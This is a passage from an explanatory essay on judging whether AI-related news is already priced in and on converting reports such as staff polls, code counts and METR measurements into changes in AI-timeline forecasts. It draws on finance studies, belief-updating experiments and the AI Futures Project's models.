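One Sunday in May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page article about a possible cure for cancer, although the journal Nature and several newspapers, including the Times itself, had reported the research more than five months earlier. Shares of EntreMed, a biotechnology company that stood to benefit, had closed at about $12 on the Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52, and over the next three weeks they closed above $30. Other biotechnology shares also rose (Huberman and Regev, 2001, *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*).

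An investor could have found the claim's first appearance in minutes, but what she should have done next is less clear. Paying $85 was a mistake, because most of Monday's opening jump disappeared. Yet for the next three weeks the shares still closed at more than double Friday's price, which is consistent with investors having paid too little attention to the story the first time. Someone who finds she overlooked an old but important result should change her forecast, even though everyone else already knows about it.

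EntreMed was an extreme case. Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured how stale news stories about many companies were by comparing each story's text with the previous ten about the same firm. Share prices responded less to stale stories than to fresh ones, so investors recognise much old news. But the price change on the day of a stale story tended to partly reverse over the following week, which suggests that even the smaller response was too large. Individual investors traded more aggressively on stale news, and the reversal was larger in shares that these investors traded heavily.

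Finance professionals are good at spotting a straight reprint, but less good at recognizing old news when an article combines facts from several places. In Fedyk and Hodson's *When Can the Market Identify Old News?* (2019), 41 finance professionals rated the novelty of headlines on a 7-point scale. Some headlines concerned an invented trucking company, Argosy. One early headline gave its good quarterly results, another reported trouble in its design business, and a later one combined the two. On average, the professionals rated new headlines 4.52, recombinations 3.03 and reprints 2.61, although the recombinations and reprints repeated the same share of earlier words. Of the participants, 72% rated recombinations as newer than reprints, and 19% did the opposite.

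Fedyk and Hodson found a matching pattern in more than 17 million articles that appeared on Bloomberg terminals from 2000 to 2014. When a larger share of a company's old news consisted of recombinations, its share price moved more the next day and was more likely to reverse over the following week. Over time, investors reacted less to old news in general, but the extra reaction to recombinations grew.

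Long articles about AI labs often recombine earlier reports. A journalist might combine a staff poll from April, a leaked model name from September and an executive's forecast from the previous year. The article may be accurate and useful but contain nothing new to a regular reader, so the forecaster in the example dates each claim separately rather than asking whether the whole article is new.

### DeepSeek and the fall in AI shares

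The Chinese company DeepSeek launched a free language model in late December 2024 and claimed to have developed it in two months at low cost (The Nightly, *DeepSeek*). On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason step by step. Machine-learning specialists noticed immediately, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), and Fortune also wrote about DeepSeek that week (Nusca, 2025, *DeepSeek*). Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by almost 17% only on Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, put the loss at nearly $600 billion. Shares in Constellation and Vistra, two American power companies, which investors had bought as a bet on AI data centres, fell by more than 19% and 27% respectively.

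Investors had some new information by the time they panicked, even though this looks like EntreMed in reverse, with published work ignored for a week until everybody started talking about it. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that outside analyses of the model had also circulated by then. A company's claim that it trained a model cheaply is much stronger evidence once independent specialists have examined it, so a careful investor might have waited for those analyses.

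The same paper notes that other important news came out in those days, so DeepSeek may not account for the whole fall. It also cites market commentary that attributed part of the reaction to DeepSeek's claim of efficient training rather than to what R1 could do. Kahn argued that DeepSeek might threaten Nvidia less than many people assumed.

When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, the market reacted almost at once, and Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% between 15 and 17 July. Perhaps investors had learned to watch Chinese releases more closely, but Kimi K3 also came with no comparable claim about efficiency, so they had less to verify first. Two releases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

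A forecaster who had read about R1 on 20 January would have learned something from the following week's independent analyses, but very little about AI timelines from the fall in Nvidia's shares. She could easily have misread the fall as a sign of slower progress and moved her dates later. But if training is cheaper than people thought, labs can build better models with the chips they have, which is a reason to expect milestones sooner.

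### When many messages share one source

Even a recent claim can reach a forecaster several times. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people allow for the repetition when they know exactly where their information comes from. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated an unknown number and earned more the closer they came. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an estimate. In one round, these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best answer was their average, 7.75.

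Half of the participants saw those four numbers. The others saw computer A's 12 and three messages, each of which averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer:

(12 + 9)/2 = 10.5  (12 + 10)/2 = 11  (12 + 0)/2 = 6

The people who saw the messages knew how these were produced and had to answer questions proving it before they started. They could therefore recover every original estimate by doubling a message and subtracting 12. Anyone who averaged the four numbers on the screen got 9.88, because A's estimate counted four times. The median answer was 8 among people who saw the original estimates and 9.1 among those who saw the messages. The true number was 10, so the people who double-counted happened to come closer in that round. Over all ten rounds, double-counting cost them almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. The two groups' answers differed clearly in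 nine of the rounds, always in the direction double-counting would produce.

For someone who ignores the overlap completely, the size of the error is

error = 3/8 × (A's estimate − average of the other three)

Here that is 3/8 × (12 − 6.33), or about 2.1. The error is large when the repeated source is far from the others and zero when it agrees with them. In the experiment, A was as likely to be too low as too high, so the errors cancelled over many rounds. They probably won't cancel for AI leaks, which are more likely to be too high.

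Most participants either corrected for the overlap fully or ignored it almost completely. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payments, people spent longer on the problem but did no better. Simplifying the problem to two computers and one averaged message nearly eliminated the error. The error also became rare when the same people worked through both versions of the task, which drew their attention to the difference.

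A forecaster can use this remedy by sketching who heard what from whom before she weighs the evidence. This will be harder for her than it was for the students, because articles rarely reveal how much they took from each other. If she can't find an independent source for a claim after a reasonable search, she should treat all its appearances as one piece of evidence.

Suppose two newspaper articles report the same anonymous leak. A forecaster began at 25% for the fast scenario and gave the leak a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which took her to 33%. If she multiplies her odds by 1.5 again for the second article, she reaches 43%. The right ratio for the second article compares how likely it was to appear in each scenario *once the leak was public*. Newspapers would repeat a popular leak in either scenario, so the ratio is about 1 and she should stay at 33%.

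The second article is stronger evidence if its reporter investigated the story herself. If she found another employee who had seen the result independently, and the forecaster assigns this a ratio of 1.4, the forecaster's probability rises to 41%. If she called a dozen employees and none would confirm the story, the ratio may be below 1, in which case the article should make the forecaster believe the leak less.

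### When a respected forecaster moves

People also update on each other's updates. Suppose the forecaster reads an audit of a lab, gives it a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the fast scenario, and raises her probability of that scenario from 25% to 50%. A few days later, another forecaster she respects announces that the same audit has shortened his timelines. If he has seen nothing else, his announcement adds no new observation of the lab, because she has already counted the audit.

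She might still learn something from how he read the audit. He may have noticed a flaw in the method or understood a technical result that she skipped. In that case she should look at his argument and change her own estimate of the audit's likelihood ratio, rather than add his update to hers.

Occasionally she should even move in the opposite direction. Say he also began at 25%, agrees that the audit has a ratio of 3, and has spent the week talking to researchers at other labs. He announces that he has gone up to 40%. That is an overall ratio of 2, so whatever he heard from the researchers must have had a ratio of 2/3:

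3 × 2/3 = 2

If his conversations are new to her, she should multiply her own odds of 1 to 1 by 2/3, which lowers her probability from 50% to 40%. His report should make her timeline longer, even though he reported that his own had become shorter. Enke and Zimmermann call this sort of correction anti-imitation, a term from the economists Eyster and Rabin. If she had treated his move as fresh evidence with a ratio of 2, she would have gone up to 67%.

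Forecasters seldom publish enough for such an exact calculation, but she can often ask him what he would have said without the audit. His starting point also matters. If his timeline was much longer than hers and the audit raised his estimate to her 50%, he has only caught up with her.

### What markets and forecasting platforms can show

Market prices and platform forecasts are dated, so hindsight can't distort them, which makes them a useful check on what people expected before a report came out. The simplest case is a market on a model's release date. If traders gave a release this month an 80% chance before a leak and 82% after it, the odds rose from 4:1 to about 4.6:1, so the traders treated the leak as having a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

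The forecaster should look at several weeks of prices rather than a single day. A lab employee could bet on what she knows, and the price would then rise before the leak and barely move after it. In a market with few traders, one large bet can also move the price a lot without any news. And a release date, as in the rumours about Fable 5's successor, may have almost no bearing on when AI will take over AI research.

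Platforms such as Metaculus, where people forecast for points and reputation rather than money, have questions that are more directly about milestones. But an aggregate forecast can change just because different people take part, so *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows named individuals instead. If five people forecast 2030 and five forecast 2040, the median is 2035. If one of the later group then stops taking part, the median becomes 2030, although nobody has changed their mind.

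*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) combines a platform's forecasts with the prices of American government bonds. It examines bond yields, the annual returns that investors get at current prices, around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

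They then sorted the releases by how the median date in a Metaculus forecast for "general artificial intelligence" moved around each one. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases that seemed to bring AGI closer, as one would expect if bond investors care about AI progress.

Yields tended to start falling 10 to 15 trading days before a model release. This is plausible, because some outsiders see models early. For example, METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Anyone who checked prices only on release day could miss much of the reaction and conclude that the model was not news.

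The releases came so close together, with 16 of the 30 in 2025, that other events could have produced the pattern. To test this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how often yields moved as much around those. For a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, the probability of a change that large by chance was about 4%, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. For 30 days on each side it was 13%, which most researchers would not count as significant. The first version of their paper, from 2025, covered only releases in 2023 and 2024 and also found that yields fell, so the pattern has at least held as new data were added.

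Even if the effect is real, nobody can read a timeline from it. Standard theory predicts that yields should rise when investors expect powerful AI sooner. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or fear that AI will kill everyone, so borrowers must offer higher returns. Falling yields could therefore mean that each release made investors slightly less hopeful about growth, or less worried about catastrophe. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points.

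Yields could also fall for other reasons while investors become more optimistic about AI. The gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy bonds with it. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour a different explanation, that faster growth would help the American government pay its debts and so make its bonds safer to hold. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight ones.

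If yields fall when AGI seems closer, they should rise when it seems further away, but they did not rise around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were good news by other measures. The Metaculus question requires one system to meet several criteria, including general robotic abilities and passing a demanding Turing test, so its median date can move later while forecasters become more confident of human-level AI before 2040. Anyone using a forecasting platform to judge whether a report was news should therefore check more than one question.

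Prices are much more useful for finding out when investors reacted to news than why. If a price doesn't move, investors may have expected the news, or they may have thought it made no difference to the asset.

### Priced in by whom?

Whether a report is already priced in depends on whose forecast is meant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the views of a panel with far longer timelines than most forecasters who follow lab news closely. The institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May.

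The panel's definition of AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert expected this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI is 50% likely to exist is later, at about 2057. That is when the experts' conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, and 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

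Kokotajlo's median for AGI, by contrast, was already the end of 2030 before the AI Futures Project shortened its medians by about a year and a half that spring. He defines AGI as TED-AI, which requires more ability than the panel's definition. The panel's other conditions account for some of the difference. An internal model can't qualify until customers can buy it at a reasonable price. The question also asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which might take a while. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report from the same panel after critics found an error involving this kind of question, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. But slow agreement and high prices are unlikely to explain a gap of about twenty years.

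When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI had an 80% success rate on METR's software tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to the year-end forecast.

Steady progress towards the expert's figure would have reached that level in early December. A forecaster who expected the time horizon to double every four months, as Kokotajlo did, would have predicted that level for late August. The result came about seven months early for the expert and three and a half months early for the faster forecaster, so neither forecast fully included it.

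Anthropic published its own test results for Mythos Preview on 7 April, almost two weeks before the survey opened. Any panellist could have read them and concluded that METR's record was about to rise sharply, but the median forecast suggests that few did. Some panellists may also have answered after 8 May, when METR's result was already public, so even when the survey date is known, it can be unclear which news a forecast reflects.

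A reader who took her median of 2050 from the panel can't assume her forecast already includes a lab's rapid progress just because Kokotajlo predicted it. She has to compare the report with what someone expecting AGI in 2050 would have predicted. If she thinks that person would have predicted much slower progress, her forecast doesn't already include the news, even if none of the forecasters she follows online are surprised by it.

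## Turning a report into a change of dates

A forecaster who has identified the new claims in a report and decided how far to believe them still has to work out how many months they should move her forecast. A claim like "AI makes our engineers four times as fast" contains no date, so it can change her date for a milestone only by changing her estimate of something the date depends on. For Automated Coder (AC), those things are how much AI helps programmers now, how fast that help is growing, how much help would count as AC, and how likely a bottleneck is to slow progress. However impressive the news is, she should leave her timeline alone if it changes none of these estimates.

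### A model with three inputs

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update includes a one-line model of AC that leaves out only the bottlenecks. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the useful quantity is the gain, or uplift − 1. The model assumes that the gain doubles at a steady rate:

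months to AC = doubling time × log2[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19, and that takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that puts AC about 21 months away, in May 2028.

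| Inputs | Doublings left | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 4.2 | 30 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Present uplift is 4 and doubling time is 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 |

If a report convinced Kokotajlo that uplift was already 4, his forecast for AC would move 8 months earlier, because the gain would be 3 instead of 1 and would need 1.6 fewer doublings. A mistake of the same size shifts the date more when uplift is low. The difference between an uplift of 1.2 and one of 2 is worth nearly a year, since a gain of 0.2 has to double more than twice to reach 1.

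The time left until AC is the number of doublings remaining multiplied by the doubling time. With 4.25 doublings left, each month cut from the doubling time brings AC forward by 4.25 months. Someone who thinks 10 doublings remain would move their date forward by 10 months on the same news, so a report of faster growth should usually move long timelines further than short ones.

A forecaster should discount a doubtful report before she puts it into the formula. Suppose she shares Kokotajlo's estimates, reads a staff poll with an uplift estimate of 4, and trusts it enough to accept 36% of the surprise. The surprise is 1.6 doublings, so she accepts a little under 0.6 of a doubling and moves her date for AC 3 months earlier instead of 8.

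Kokotajlo drew his inputs from several sources. He treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift because METR's second trial with programmers had found values between 1.04 and 1.2. METR (2026) thought these values were probably too low. Anthropic's staff survey pointed to 4, and Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone. The threshold of 20 is rounded down from the 32 given by the Project's full model, which makes no allowance for AIs that can do every coding task but do some less efficiently than people.

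### Matching a report to an input

Staff polls, productivity trials and counts of merged code are evidence about the current level of uplift. To estimate how fast uplift is growing, a forecaster needs at least two comparable measurements from different times.

The AI Futures Project tried this with Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift minus 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But the second survey was about Mythos Preview, which scored above Anthropic's long-run AECI trend. The Project therefore treated the model as if it had arrived when the trend would have reached its score, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

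Even the corrected figure is fragile. The first survey's 1.25 was a median among some of the company's heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second survey's 4 was a geometric mean. The starting gain was also so small that a slightly different answer would have changed the result a lot. If the first survey had found 1.5, the uncorrected doubling time would have been 2.7 months.

Evidence about the threshold is rarer. It comes from watching what AI can and can't do when given a whole project, and from learning which parts of the job engineers still have to do themselves. If a lab's staff report that agents now write nearly everything but can't be trusted to decide when the work is finished, a forecaster might raise the uplift she requires for AC.

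Bottlenecks mostly affect the late part of a distribution. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AC will arrive between 10 and 32 months from now if nothing delays it, with all dates equally likely. She also sees a 30% chance that a chip shortage will delay it beyond 32 months, so her median is about 26 months. She then reads that the lab has secured the chips it needs, and she lowers that chance to 10%. Her median moves to 22 months. Her 10th percentile moves by less than a month, but her 80th percentile moves from somewhere beyond 32 months to about 30.

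In the August update, Halstead suggested that a less tangible bottleneck could slow the growth of uplift. AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its narrow technical skill and become the main obstacle. Shortcomings in both have limited uplift all along, so the past trend already includes some of their effect.

One figure can also affect several inputs. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote in April 2026 that if he came to believe Anthropic's fourfold figure, his median for AC would go from 4 years away to about 1.3. He said almost all of this change would come from learning that AI was further along than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress from then on.

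The simple model explains a good part of Greenblatt's reaction. He believed that AI made research engineering about 1.75 times as fast, a gain of 0.75 over working without AI. Reaching 20 times as fast means a gain of 19, which takes 4.7 doublings, or about 10 months each if spread over four years. An uplift of 4 is a gain of 3, two doublings above 0.75, so it accounts for about 20 of the 32 months by which his median would move. He wasn't using this model, so the two needn't agree exactly.

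He actually thought it very unlikely that the true figure was 4, and his complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic knew what the company meant by it. He set out several possible meanings:

- *Serial labour acceleration.* AI is as useful as having every employee work, think and hold meetings X times as fast.
- *Parallel labour acceleration.* AI is as useful as having X times as many employees.
- *Current work acceleration.* Last week's work would have taken X times as long without AI.

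Having ten times as many engineers helps much less than having engineers who are ten times as fast, because a larger group has to divide up the work and wait for one another. The last meaning is also weaker than it sounds, since last week's work includes things people did only because AI made them easy. A forecaster who puts 4 into the formula without checking which meaning the staff had in mind could easily be off by most of a year.

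### From merged code to uplift

Companies more often publish raw counts than estimates of uplift. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were contributing 8 times as many lines of code per day as they had before AI coding tools. The company added that this figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

Thomas Kwa of METR worked out in July what the figure might mean for researchers. He began with a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies inputs together after raising each to a power:

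research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. He also assumed that AI does not help with thinking, writing or planning experiments. If code output rises by a factor of 8 and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83.

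The uplift depends heavily on the choice of β. If researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, their uplift would be the cube root of 8, or 2. If they spent a quarter, it would be about 1.7.

Kwa then relaxed the assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. This hardly changes the answer, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly.

| Extra code as a replacement for other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
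|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderate (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Good | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement, researchers will spend most of their time on other things. They can then write 8 times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees many hours for the rest of their research. If code is a good replacement, they will spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same amount of code. Their total output is about the same in both cases. This is partly luck, because the assumption has no effect when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure happened to be close to that.

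The larger doubts are about the code itself. AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would be costly, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write wordy code. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten programmers with usable data wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for this with a middle value of 1.83, real code output at Anthropic would have risen by a factor of 4.4, and researcher uplift would be around 2.

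Kwa did not think wordiness could explain most of the increase, because code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. He also considered that people might be using AI to write things they barely need, such as a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on one another, or writing code because it has become fun. He found all these explanations somewhat plausible, but thought they were unlikely to bring researcher uplift below 2. His central estimate of uplift was about 2.5.

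Others at METR disagreed with Kwa. Nate Rush accepted that an uplift of 2 was plausible, but he thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single metric. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5 times, and the square root of that is 1.6. He also had more doubts than Kwa about which employees the figure covers.

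A forecaster who wants to use the eightfold figure in the simple model needs coding uplift, because the threshold of 20 applies to coding. Kwa's 2.83 is the wrong input because it covers all of a researcher's work. If engineers still spend the same share of their time coding, coding uplift equals the increase in useful code. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the possible readings of the eightfold figure give very different dates.

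| Reading of the eightfold figure | Coding uplift | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|
| All the new code is as good as the old | 8 | 7 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 12 |
| Rush's discounts for wordiness and low value | 2.5 | 18 |

Someone at Anthropic could easily narrow this range by sampling AI-written code and checking how much of it anyone needed. Outsiders can't do that, so they should probably give most weight to the lower readings, because the company itself called the figure an overstatement.

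Estimates of time saved need similar treatment. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate, from 5,305 records of work that seven METR employees had done with Claude Code, how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. They measure current acceleration, and only on tasks where people had chosen to use AI, so the uplift across a whole job must be smaller. Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that, on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced more than an experienced programmer could in 24 hours without AI. The rising share is evidence that uplift is growing, but it doesn't show how large the uplift is for the typical engineer.

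### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons along with its dates, so a reader can see which input each piece of evidence changed.

| Update | Main reason for the change | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | New model | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Faster growth and, for Kokotajlo, a lower threshold | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
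| August 2026 | New methods and small adjustments | Little changed | Little changed |

The December change had little to do with news. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* compares the new model with the one behind *AI 2027*, using Lifland's estimates and a milestone slightly stronger than AC. The date moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of the five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and it also contained a bug. Two more years came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and from counting the computing power that experiments need. New estimates of other inputs added the last year, including 0.6 years because AI's time horizons had grown more slowly than the Project had predicted.

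The Project traced only that 0.6 of a year to a measurement that fell short of its forecast. A reader who took the five-year shift as a sign that the labs had slowed down would have been badly wrong. A forecaster who had never relied on the old model had no error to correct, and so had little reason to make the same shift.

According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the earlier model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. It moved to 2035 that November because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, persuaded him.

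In April 2026 the dates moved because of evidence. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on the fast trend in METR's time horizons, although in December Kokotajlo had thought it more likely than not that AI progress would slow within a year or two. METR's revised version of the measure also showed faster growth than the old one. Lifland cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo made a slightly larger cut, to 4. According to the AI Futures Project, Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his threshold for AC from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year.

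By a rough calculation, the faster growth shortened the forecast about three times as much as the lower threshold did. That spring, the best AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours at 80% reliability. The earlier threshold of three working years is about 6,000 hours, which is 12 doublings away. Those doublings take 66 months at 5.5 months each, or 48 months at 4 months each. Lowering the threshold to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or another 6 months. The remaining 42 months would put AC in late 2029, later than Kokotajlo's mid-2028, because the doublings themselves get shorter in his full model.

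In December he had also mentioned private information that pointed towards somewhat shorter timelines, and he expected to shorten his own within a few months. A forecaster can expect his median to shift in a particular direction without breaking the rules of probability, but a reader could reasonably have treated his published date as a little late. When he did shorten his timelines, he mostly cited public measurements.

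The Project gives little weight to insiders' predictions. It listed them last among its reasons for the April change and gave no number for their effect. Other forecasters' opinions had a more visible effect in August. Kokotajlo thought the survey evidence implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but he used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sensed slower growth. In the simple model, that deference moves the forecast date of AC 6 months later.

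The August update added coding uplift and company revenue to time horizons as ways to estimate when AC will arrive. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the authors could guess what a company would earn on reaching AC and estimate the corresponding score. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results before choosing, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output when he set his uplift inputs.

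They also compared events with *AI 2027* and found them moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo brought his date forward by one month to reflect this. Lifland set his date later than the model's, mainly to allow for errors in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. The Project revised its dates again in November 2026, when Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

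### Guessed thresholds and bending trends

Nobody has seen an Automated Coder (AC), so every threshold is a guess. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether AC would need a time horizon of one month or of 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, so with a doubling time of 4 months, choosing it delays AC by almost three and a half years. A wrong guess about uplift matters less, since raising the threshold from 20 to 100 delays AC by only 12 months. That is a good reason to prefer uplift, but present uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon.

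Forecasters also borrow one another's guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". If two models draw on the same small group of people, a forecaster should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

The steady doubling is another assumption. In the December model, Kokotajlo's date for AC was about five years later if time horizons grew exponentially than if each doubling came faster than the last. The simple uplift model is less sensitive because it has fewer doublings to go, but AC would still be 29 months away instead of 21 if each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, and 15 months away if each took 20% less time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz likewise said of exponentials that a slight change in acceleration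 can move the dates dramatically.

The trend could slow down or speed up. Kokotajlo suspected that progress had sped up since 2024 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they could not do at that pace for long. But AI that speeds up research should make later doublings faster, and the full model includes this effect.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam objected that extrapolations from test scores had already failed in real offices. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This counts against forecasts that rely on time horizons, though four months at one company is a short record. It counts less against forecasts based on uplift, which is at least an attempt to measure real work. But a forecaster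 who has been using AECI or time horizons to estimate how fast uplift is growing should lengthen her doubling time.

Faster coding also does not speed up research by the same factor. Researchers need computing power for their experiments, and Greenblatt's rough formula allows for this:

speed of AI research = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

If employees work 4 times as fast with the same computing power, research goes 2.15 times as fast. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and a third to larger training runs, which employees' speed doesn't affect. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast.

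Estimates of the labour speed-up needed to double the overall pace differ widely. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3x, and he thought the Project's model would give about 8x. Anthropic had written that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about 40x. Kwa used Greenblatt's exponents and got a lower figure, 3.5x, only because he considered research alone, without the training runs.

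By this arithmetic, a company could reach the threshold for AC without doubling its overall pace. Suppose coding uplift is 20, coding used to take half of researchers' time, and AI helps with nothing else. Kwa's method puts researcher uplift at 4.5, and Greenblatt's formula converts that to a 1.85-fold speedup in overall progress. With other exponents that Greenblatt finds somewhat plausible, the speedup ranges from 1.4 to 2.2. These figures are probably too low, because an AI that could do all of a company's coding would surely help with some of the other work.

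The Project treats the choice of research directions and experiments, which it calls research taste, as a separate skill. In August, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, a new group. The higher estimate shortens the time between AC and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) but doesn't change his modelled date for AC. By contrast, a poll about coding speed can bring the date for AC forward, but a forecaster who moves her date for SAR by the same number of months is assuming that AI's taste will be as good at the earlier AC date as it would have been at the later one.

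## The November 2026 report on Anthropic and how forecasters responded

METR's report on Anthropic is a good test of these methods. Anthropic had already published estimates of the quantity METR set out to measure, and the AI Futures Project had published forecasts with dates less than three months earlier. METR also gave a range for its estimate, so a forecaster can calculate roughly how much the estimate should have changed her forecast.

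### What METR measured

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. The scores therefore came from Anthropic's own testing, and METR analysed them.

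METR plotted the AECI scores of Anthropic's models against time. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day most employees got access as its date. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, reports a slope of about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. The later slope is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

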